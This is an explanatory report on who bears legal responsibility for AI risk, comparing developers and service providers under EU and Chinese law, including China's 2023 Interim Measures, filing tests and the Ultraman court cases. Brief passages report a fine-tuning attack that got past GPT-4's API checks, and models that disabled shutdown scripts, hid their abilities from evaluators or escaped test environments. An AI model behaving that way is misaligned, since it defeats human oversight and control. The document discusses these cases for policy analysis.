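# Service providers or model developers: who answers to the law for AI risk

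## From training to use: who can see and control what

A law on AI risk has to specify which person or company must take precautions and answer to an authority or court if harm follows. Governments have chosen different parties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services place responsibility on the company that offers a service to the public, and treat that company as the producer of the content. The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the company that trained the model. The frontier developer laws of California and New York do much the same for models among the most capable of their time.

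Sometimes one company trains a model and also runs the chatbot that the public uses, so it makes no difference whether the law holds the developer or the service provider responsible. Often these are separate companies, and the one the law names may be unable to see a problem, or may see it but be unable to stop it. How likely this is depends on how the model gets from training to use.

### From training to a working product

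A *model developer* is the company that trains a model. In training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called *weights*, until its outputs improve. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file can run or change the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, which is much of the reason a developer can lose control of its model.

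Laws often sort models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication. One threshold in EU law is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that developers know whether they have crossed that threshold because they control the computers. Compute is a rougher measure of danger, however. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that even a less advanced model could in theory pose unacceptable risks once somebody else has greatly improved it.

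A developer can use a finished model within the company, for testing and staff work, before anyone else gets access. During this *internal use*, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists making authorities aware of significant internal use as a problem that still needs research.

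If the developer then releases the model, it can keep the weights on a company's servers. Users of such a *hosted model* send their requests through an app, a website or an *API*, an interface through which one company's software calls another company's model. The developer can instead let anyone download the weights, which makes it an *open-weight model*. Releasing the weights is irreversible, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still release them later.

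Other people can change the model too. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of data, for example to make a model better at medical notes or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of such techniques in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People can also leave the weights alone and change the tools the model can use or its *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

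The chain includes several parties besides the developer. A *host* runs a model on its own computers for others, as Amazon Bedrock does, or stores weights for download, as Hugging Face does. A host that runs the model handles every request, while one that only stores the file learns little beyond the fact that someone downloaded it. A *modifier* fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model. There are many modifiers. Hugging Face alone reportedly held over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A *service provider* offers users a working product or interface, whether or not it trained the model inside. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank, and a *user* is whoever makes the request. One company can have several of these roles at once. OpenAI, for example,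 trains the GPT models and also runs a store where others share applications made with those models.

### Two meanings of "provider"

Chinese and European law use the word "provider" for different companies. Article 22 of China's 2023 rules defines providers as those who use generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API, according to the translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The rules cover only services to the public in mainland China (Library of Congress, 2023). A company that offers that public a chatbot built on somebody else's model is therefore a provider even if it has trained nothing, while a laboratory that trains a model but offers that public no service is not.

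The EU's AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under the rules on general-purpose models, the provider is the model's maker. A firm that builds a product around another company's model is also a provider, but of the system rather than the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore counts three roles in the Act: model providers, system providers and deployers.

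Suppose a company in Shanghai downloads one of the Qwen models, which Alibaba trained, and offers the public a chatbot that runs on it. The Shanghai company is the provider in the Chinese sense, but Alibaba is the provider of the Qwen model in the EU sense. "Deployer" also has more than one meaning. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and use "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts a model and "user" for the organisation that the Act calls a deployer. "Model developer" and "service provider" avoid most of this confusion.

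### Four ways to run a model

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. For questions of control, four arrangements account for most cases.

| | Developer runs its own service | Another firm's app uses the developer's API | Another firm hosts downloaded weights | A user runs the weights at home |
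|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test the model before release? | Developer, with full access | Developer tests the model; the app firm tests its app, by sending requests | Developer before publication; host before it opens its service | Developer before publication |
| Who holds the logs of use? | Developer | Developer has the requests; app firm has the user accounts and conversations | Host | The user, if anyone |
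| Who can refuse or cut off a user? | Developer | App firm, user by user; developer, by refusing requests or closing the app's access | Host | Nobody |
| Who can change or recall the model? | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer; the app firm can change its prompts and filters or switch supplier | Host, for its own copy | The user, for that copy; nobody can recall it |
| Who can tell that a copy has been modified? | Developer | Developer, for fine-tuning through its API, though not reliably | Host, by comparing its file with the published one | The user; others only if the copy circulates, and then by inference |

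When a developer runs its own service, one company holds every power in the table. It can see text and accounts, but it still has to guess users' purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that companies with closed models can monitor use but have only a narrow view of what people do with the outputs.

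When a firm builds an app on a developer's API, the two can see and control different things. The developer can run tests that need the weights or the training data. The app firm knows who its customers are and what the app is for, but it can examine the model only through the API. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, states that each organisation in such a chain sees only the prompts it wrote. This is clearly true of the app firm, which cannot see any instructions the developer may have added. It is less clear for the developer, whose servers receive the app firm's prompt with each request, though what the developer can look up afterwards depends on what it keeps. The developer's control over fine-tuning is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API to act on harmful instructions, and got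 past the checks meant to catch this.

Once another firm hosts downloaded weights, the developer has little view of or control over how the model is used. The host can test the model, alter it or take it offline, though it usually lacks the training data. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the host is free to ignore it. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against misuse but no technical means of stopping it. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the allegations of such use as evidence that such terms offer little practical security after release. If another company rents the model from the host and builds its own app on it, the logs are divided between the two much as they are between a developer and a company using its API.

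With weights on a user's own machine nobody else sees anything, and nobody can refuse a request. Hosts that store the file can take it down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers and a weak one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Cost is some protection too. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect that risk to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. They also give the reason not to lean on this too heavily: a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result, and ordinary users then need only download it. (Somebody who rents a cloud computer for the purpose does depend on a company that can switch the machine off.)

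Researchers can trace altered copies to a degree, by trying to infer which original a copy descends from or by placing a watermark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues judge that both methods fail against an opponent who makes some effort, but that they make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards. No one has a full count of the models in circulation. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had to estimate the spread of Chinese open-weight models from download numbers and published derivatives, because there is no central record of where people run them.

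A model can pass from one arrangement to another. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. The company gave up some control at each step. A developer could also lose control through theft, without time to prepare, because a thief with a hosted model's weights could run it and remove its safeguards in private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

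### Seeing, acting and answering

A well-chosen regulated party can see a risk, act on it, and be held answerable for it. Reed and colleagues follow the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor in arguing that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. Teichmann uses four grounds for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability corresponds to seeing a risk, and control and capability correspond to acting on it. Benefit is different because profiting from a model gives a company some reason to pay for the harm the model does, but doesn't help the company notice that harm.

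Reed and colleagues argue that nobody sees the whole chain from training to use. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not all the uses that customers will find. The firms in the middle adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of flaws that developers or the firms in the middle have already found. Some risks arise only when parts from several companies are combined, so no company could have found them alone. A law that puts every duty on one party will therefore make that party liable for some things it could neither know nor control. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, and add duties for the others according to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. Starting from the user carries a danger, though. *Regulating AI Agents*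 points to settings where software companies have shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this can undermine risk management when users lack practical control.

The law can change who knows what, since a duty to test or keep logs produces information that didn't exist before. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) allows for this by saying that developers should take on the tasks for which they have, or could develop, either enough information and ability to act constructively or substantially more than others in the chain. A penalty on service providers can also work indirectly, by giving them good reason to demand test results from their suppliers. But this helps only where the supplier has the information, and the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what strangers do with it.

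The developer of an open-weight model controls it completely until publication and has very little control afterwards. Teichmann reasons that holding the developer to some duties becomes impractical once the weights are out, and that the burden should shift to whoever adopts the model. This seems right for monitoring and cutting off users, but it is a poor argument for lighter testing before release, which is the developer's last chance to act while it still has full control. Tse and colleagues argue for more caution at that stage. They want developers of open-weight models to set lower thresholds for concern, and to test for what a skilled modifier could get out of the weights instead of how the model behaves as released.

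The law cannot always hold to account the party that can see and control how a model is used. Someone who runs a model at home sees the most of its use and fully controls that copy, but may be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay. A large developer is easy to find and fine, even when it could not have prevented the harm. Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both acknowledge that it is still unsettled who should answer when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

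Three questions therefore apply to any law, ruling or incident in this field:

- On dangerous capability: who could have found out that the model was able to do serious harm, who could have held it back, and is that the party the law named?
- On misuse in deployment: who could see the harmful use while it was going on, who could refuse the request or close the account, and is that the party the law named?
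- On fine-tuning: who could tell that someone had changed the model and what the change did, who could prevent the change or keep the altered copy from spreading, and is that the party the law named?

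## China's 2023 rules on generative AI services

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them on 10 July 2023. China still has no general AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a "small-incision" method in which regulators write separate rules for each technology or use as it becomes a concern. Before the Interim Measures, they had written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media such as deepfakes. Like those earlier rules, the Interim Measures deal with internet services and what they show people.

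### Who counts as a provider

Article 2, in the translation in AGORA, expressly excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. So a bank can give its staff an internal chatbot, and a laboratory can train and test the most powerful model in the country, without coming under the Measures. The exclusion depends on who is offered the service, regardless of the model's size or capabilities. General laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply to the bank and the laboratory.

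Article 22 counts services offered through an API, so a developer with no chatbot of its own can be a provider if it sells access to its model. The text is less clear about a developer whose API customers are all companies, because Article 2 requires a service to the public. The filing system has made this uncertainty less important in practice, since an app can take the easier route to approval only if it calls a model that is already on file.

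For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in effect means blocking them.

### What it means to be the producer

Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". The term comes from China's general rules on online content, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which have applied since 2020. Under the Provisions, platforms must check what other people post and remove and report illegal posts, while producers, who make or publish the content themselves, must not produce illegal content. The Provisions list 11 types of illegal information and nine types of "unhealthy" information, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

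Article 9 thus treats a chatbot company like the author of a post, rather than like the social media site that hosts it. Telling the regulator that a user asked for the text, or that another firm trained the model, is a weak defence. The comparison with an author is imperfect, since nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. A better reason for the rule is that the company can change the system that writes the answers, which a platform can't do with its users. But this is fully true only if the company trained its own model. A company that rents one can change little beyond the instructions and filters around it.

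Article 9 settles who answers to the regulator. Civil courts have had to work out separately when a provider must pay damages.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is doing something illegal with the service, it must take measures against the user, ranging from a warning to ending the service, and must also keep the records and report to the authorities.

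Both duties begin when a provider discovers a problem, but Article 14 does not specify how hard a provider has to look. The technical standards are more specific. TC260's 2024 document called for providers to screen user inputs and to take measures such as suspending service after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lets the provider set the number but still requires screening and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Article 11 limits what providers can store, however, by forbidding them to unlawfully keep inputs that could identify the user.

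The penalties also centre on the service. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws set none, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The April 2023 draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but regulators removed it from the final text, according to the Library of Congress. A suspension can cost a consumer chatbot company far more than that fine, but it has little effect on a developer that has no service to suspend.

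### Duties that reach the developer

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the legal term for generating or altering media with techniques such as deep learning, took effect in January 2023. They cover both service providers and "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind a service. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of China's AI rules by three lawyers, both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. So a firm that sells a face-swapping tool to a video app can have its own filing duty, even if it never deals with the app's users.

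The deep synthesis rules remain in force, but the Interim Measures do not use this category. The Measures apply to a model developer as a provider if it offers a service or an API. Otherwise, they affect it through the requirements they place on providers that use its model.

Article 7 contains most of those demands. Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent where personal information requires it, and take effective measures to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires them to set clear rules for the people who label data and to spot-check their work. These are rules on development when the provider trained the model itself. A provider that uses someone else's model must still answer for the model's lawful origin, although it has probably never seen the training data. The April 2023 draft stated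 directly that providers were responsible for the legitimacy of their sources of pre-training data. The Library of Congress notes that the final version replaced this wording with the duty to take effective measures on quality. The final version still requires lawful sources.

Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. A start-up that rents a model would have to get most of the answers from its supplier.

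Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These are roughly services that could influence what many people think or lead them to act together.

The CAC now runs two procedures for such services. The more demanding one is *filing*, in which the provider submits a safety assessment and the service goes on a national list. The lighter one is *registration*, which the CAC's local offices handle for apps and functions that directly call a model already on file, through an API or otherwise. TC260's 2024 document required a provider that built its service on a third party's foundation model to choose one that was on file. This gives developers a commercial reason to file, because a model that isn't on file is of little use to anyone building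 a product for the Chinese public.

The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by about two thirds in ten months, while registrations more than doubled. The public increasingly uses products from companies that did not train the underlying model.

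Three of the 133 services filed in September and October run on the user's phone. For such services, the national standard is meant to preserve some of the control that a provider normally loses when a model leaves its servers. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export, and send out security patches when the phone is online. These safeguards are absent when somebody downloads a model and runs it independently.

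### A start-up on another firm's model

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu offers the public a chatbot that advises tenants in disputes with landlords. The start-up has not trained a model itself. It sends each question through an API to a large developer's model, which is on file with the CAC.

The regulator learns a good deal about the developer from the filing. Under TC260's 2024 document, the assessment report submitted with a filing must state whether the provider meets each requirement and include supporting material. The report covers samples of the training data, data labelling and the model's answers to test questions. If the developer did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign, including its legal representative, though one person may sign in two capacities. Officials can then request more information under Article 19.

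The regulator learns mainly that the start-up's app exists, who runs it and which model it calls. Local offices may ask for more, but the lighter route only makes sense if the filing has already covered the model. A live app must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page.

App stores add another check. In November 2026, Apple opened a page where developers of AI apps for mainland China submit compliance information, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers of existing apps have until 31 January 2027 to submit theirs. A start-up that uses another firm's technology may have to upload an authorisation or usage agreement, so Apple, a private company, will also be checking the connection between app and model.

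Suppose a tenant uses the chatbot to forge a court order. The start-up is the party the Measures name, and it is well placed to act because it has the account and the conversation and can warn or suspend the tenant. Now suppose the model readily forges court orders for anyone who asks. Article 14 then calls for a correction to the model, which the start-up can't make. The start-up can add a filter, complain to the developer or move to another model on file. The developer can retrain the model, and it has the same duty under Article 14 if its API makes it a provider too. But it first has to learn of the problem from its own API traffic or from the start-up.

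If the start-up fine-tunes the model instead of just calling it, the lighter route no longer clearly applies, because the earlier tests cover only the original model.

### What the safety tests cover

The national standard has applied since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31.

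| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
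| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in services that need higher safety | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medical or financial services | 20 |

At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. TC260's 2024 document, on which the drafters based the standard, explains how to sample. Testers check answers by human review, by keywords and with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and for each method they put at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the model. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refuses every question on these subjects would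 fail.

Training data is also checked. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or unhealthy.

None of the 31 risks is a cyber, biological or loss-of-control capability, though a question about making a weapon might fall under terrorism, national security or danger to health. The tests check whether answers contain forbidden content, not whether the model can break into a network when given tools and many attempts, guide a novice through laboratory work, or evade an attempt to shut it down. A model could be very good at all of these and still pass if it gave acceptable answers to the questions in the bank. The pass mark is also too lenient for such risks. One bad answer in ten to provocative questions may be tolerable for offensive text, but with a pathogen, a single good set of instructions could be enough to cause serious harm.

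The standard includes requirements related to cybersecurity, such as regular inspections for backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs. These protect the model and its users from attackers but do not show how much the model could help an attacker.

In a 2024 document, the Chinese standards committee TC260 asks providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document sets no test for any of these risks. The committee's 2025 governance framework, which is separate from the filing tests, lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, according to China Daily.

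In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says China's rules focus more on information control and data protection, while California's law makes companies plan for catastrophic risks. The latest state benchmark project doesn't appear to change China's focus much. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies to help build the benchmark. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and it too has 31 risks in five categories.

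### The case for regulating the service

Most of the harms on the list, such as insulting answers and false medical claims, reach people through a service. The service provider has the accounts and conversations, so it can intervene the same day. The standard also requires protection suited to the risk when a service is used in critical infrastructure, medicine, psychological counselling or finance. The developer of a general model may not know which of these uses its customers plan.

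Regulating service providers also leaves research outside the Measures. A university group can train and test models without filing anything under them, and so can a company with nothing on the market yet. This was evidently part of the purpose, since the Measures also encourage innovation in algorithms, chips and software, and the final version is milder than the draft in several places.

Enforcement is easier too, because the authorities can check a public service by using it, while they would find it much harder to learn what a developer is doing with a model internally. The Legal 500 reports that the CAC began a national campaign in April 2026 against problems that included missing filings, weak content review and unlabelled AI content, and opened a platform for public complaints in June.

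The main objection is that a model can be dangerous without being offered as a public service. A developer could train a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and use it only internally, and the Measures would require no filing or test. Staff could misuse it, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could do damage during a test. A developer could also publish the weights without offering any service. Companies in China that then built public products on them would be providers, but people who ran the model privately or abroad would not. The developer's legal position would be unclear.

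The Measures' focus on service providers leaves a smaller gap than it might seem, because China's best-known developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, also run public services and so eventually have to file. But they may have used a model internally for months before filing, and the accompanying tests are about content. The Measures therefore often apply to the company that could find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but only in its role as a service provider, and they don't require it to check.

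Trial measures on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, partly fill the gap, as they apply to AI activities more broadly than the 2023 rules. According to The Legal 500, most such activities need a review by the organisation's own ethics committee, and some high-risk ones, such as highly autonomous AI in safety-critical situations, may also need a review by outside experts. These requirements can apply to a developer before it has any public service. But an ethics review isn't a capability test, and the developer's own committee usually carries it out.

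### How far the approach has widened

Since 2024, Chinese policy documents have dealt more with development and with parties other than the service provider. Few of these documents bind companies so far.

| Text | Whom or what it addresses | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Providers of services to the mainland public | Binding |
| National safety standard (2025) | Service providers | Recommended, but used in filing |
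| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (added 2025) | The state's own tasks in AI | Binding law, without detailed duties for companies |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Organisations carrying out AI activities | Binding, on a trial basis |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Developers, service providers and users | Not binding |
| Lifecycle safety standards (announced November 2026) | AI from development to deployment | Planned, with no text or date |
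| Scholars' draft AI laws | Developers, providers and users | None |

The new article in the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and safety supervision. The article is useful as a statutory basis for later, more detailed rules on AI, but a company could not work out its duties from the article alone.

The five-year plan of March 2026 addresses the parties more directly, calling for a clearer definition of the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, and for risk management over the full life cycle of AI, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Such plans guide the people who write rules. In May, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.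 The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes furthest in dividing responsibility for safety. One of its principles is to clarify the separate responsibilities of model and algorithm developers, service providers and users. It applies this principle in four sets of guidelines, which cover research and development, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. An appendix addresses the risks of AI agents.

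The framework also covers dangers that the filing tests miss. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It warns that AI lets people with little technical skill carry out complex cyberattacks. According to the framework, the developer of a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With an open model, it adds, others can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The framework describes who can see and control what much better than the 2023 rules do, but it is only guidance. According to the Legal 500, the previous edition was not legally binding, although it influenced later rules and standards. The new edition has the same legal status.

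In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and others, says that the government also plans laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and rules for important uses of AI. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are likely to be covered. If the standards follow the usual Chinese pattern, their effect will depend largely on whether they are mandatory or recommended, and on whether the CAC makes them part of filing. A recommended standard is close to binding if a company must meet it before launching a model, but it would remain advisory for models the company never launches.

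A general AI law could settle the matter. The National People's Congress had one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. Scholars have written their own drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would create an AI regulator, set special duties for foundation models and require licences for high-risk activities.

The other main proposal, which AGORA lists as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), would divide the duties in more detail. It covers development as well as provision and use. Developers would answer for the quality of training data and help providers inform users. Providers would have to tell users about the product's limits, label its output, stop illegal content and act against users who break the law. Both would have to assess risks before offering a product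 and keep logs.

The draft has stricter rules for "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, number of parameters or scale of use. Their developers and providers would each have to set up a specialised safety body, assess the risks at least once a year, report the problems they find and prepare an emergency plan. So a powerful model could fall under the law because of its size, even if it isn't part of a chatbot. However, only the provider would have to register critical AI.

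## Chinese courts on liability: the Ultraman cases and the 2026 opinions

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes a service provider answer to the regulator as the producer of what its AI generates, but anyone seeking compensation has to sue. Until September 2026, Chinese judges decided such suits under general copyright and civil law, without national guidance on AI. The Shanghai company that holds the Chinese licence for Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero who is very popular in China, brought two early suits. In Guangzhou it sued a company that rented a model from another firm, and in Hangzhou it sued the operator of a platform where users altered a model themselves.

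### Guangzhou: a service on a rented model

The Guangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, ruled on 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website with an AI drawing function for paying members. The site passed each prompt through an API to another company's model and displayed the resulting picture. The defendant had not trained an image model itself. When the licensee asked for Ultraman, it got recognisable pictures of him and some hybrids, such as an Ultraman with long hair. The court held that the website had infringed the rights to copy and to adapt the character.

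To decide on damages, the court asked whether the website had been careless. It based its standard of care partly on administrative rules (the Interim Measures and the rules on deep synthesis). The website had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing others' rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including costs, of the 300,000 it sought, reasoning that providers should not carry too heavy a burden while the industry was young.

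The website had already blocked some words by then, but other Ultraman-related terms still produced images of him. The court ordered it to extend the filter until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar images. The licensee also wanted the website to delete Ultraman material from the training data. The court refused because the website had not trained the model and so had no such data.

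The order therefore left the model unchanged. Any other service that called the same API could still generate images of Ultraman, unless the developer acted voluntarily or the licensee sued again. A filter is also a weaker remedy than a change to the model, because it catches only the words somebody thought to block or the pictures a classifier recognises. Users can look for a description that gets round both, though an occasional failure hardly matters for a cartoon character.

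### Hangzhou: a platform for other people's fine-tuning

The Hangzhou platform offered a third party's open-source image model and tools to adapt it. Users could upload pictures of a character to train a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that makes the model draw that character reliably, and then publish it on the platform for others to use. Some users did this with Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform in September 2024 and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,100). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment that December.

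The users had chosen the pictures and trained the LoRAs, so the courts did not treat the platform as the direct infringer. They held it liable for helping users infringe, which under Chinese law requires that it knew or should have known of the infringement and failed to take reasonable measures. The evidence of knowledge was strong because Ultraman is famous and pictures of him appeared prominently on the platform, including in a category for well-known characters. After the licensee sued, the platform blocked the material and began checking for infringement, which suggested that it could have done so earlier. The courts also expected more care from the platform because it made money from the service, including through membership fees.

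A company can thus be liable for fine-tuning it didn't do. This seems right for a platform that stores the altered copy, shows it to visitors and runs it for them. But the reasoning applies less widely than it may appear to. If the users had given their LoRAs meaningless names and kept them private, the platform would have had a much better defence. There would have been no platform to sue if they had trained at home on downloaded weights. Nobody sued the original model's developer, who could not see any of this.

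### Guidance from the Supreme People's Court

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, published its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (2026), 24 articles on how judges should handle AI disputes. Opinions of this kind are policy documents. According to the lawyer Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, they create no new law but guide courts in applying existing law, and carry considerable authority in practice. The court could have issued a formal judicial interpretation instead. Such interpretations are meant to last and often take a long time to draft, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), a blog about the court.

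Article 3 makes fault the general rule. Chinese civil law has three standards. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under presumed fault, the defendant has to prove that it was not careless, and under no-fault liability, carelessness is irrelevant. Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them. Product liability is one such area, and the opinions apply it to AI in physical products such as self-driving cars. In *规则转译*, a commentary in Legal Daily, Sun Haoliang (2026) defends treating generative AI differently on the ground that it mainly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone. This description is fair for a chatbot but less accurate for an agent that can operate other software.

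A Hangzhou case shows how the fault rule affects users. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company that ran the chatbot, which had also trained the model, for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise, for itself or for the company. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care and that Liang had not shown any loss. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions another case, in which a provider was held responsible for an AI that invented criminal charges.

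Under Article 3, judges assessing fault should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how large and widespread the risk was. They should also consider what measures developers and providers took to prevent harm, what was technically possible for them, and how far users could foresee and control the harm. English summaries tend to apply foresight and control to all parties, as Zhao does, but the Chinese sentence applies them to users. The difference may be small in practice, since a company would struggle to prevent harm it could not foresee or control. Under Article 2, judges dividing liability among developers, providers and users should also consider how control differs between open and closed models.

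程 (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary in The Beijing News, sums up the approach as a rule that whoever can control the risk bears the duty. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the document but thinks the standard for fault and the limits of exemption for open and closed models still need work.

### Liability after notice

Under Article 7, if a generative AI service produces something that damages a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights, that person can notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. A provider that then fails to act promptly, for instance by stopping the output, is liable for the harm.

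The same article makes users liable if they deliberately provoke unlawful output, for example by prompting a model to invent a sexual rumour about a neighbour. The provider can also become liable if it receives notice and doesn't promptly stop the output or block the prompts. Under Article 8, a victim facing harm that would be hard to repair can ask a court for an injunction against the user, the platform or the AI provider.

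The court borrowed this rule from the law on internet platforms, which are generally not liable for users' posts if they remove them promptly after notice. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, justified the rule at the press conference by saying that providers cannot know in advance what users will type or review each answer.

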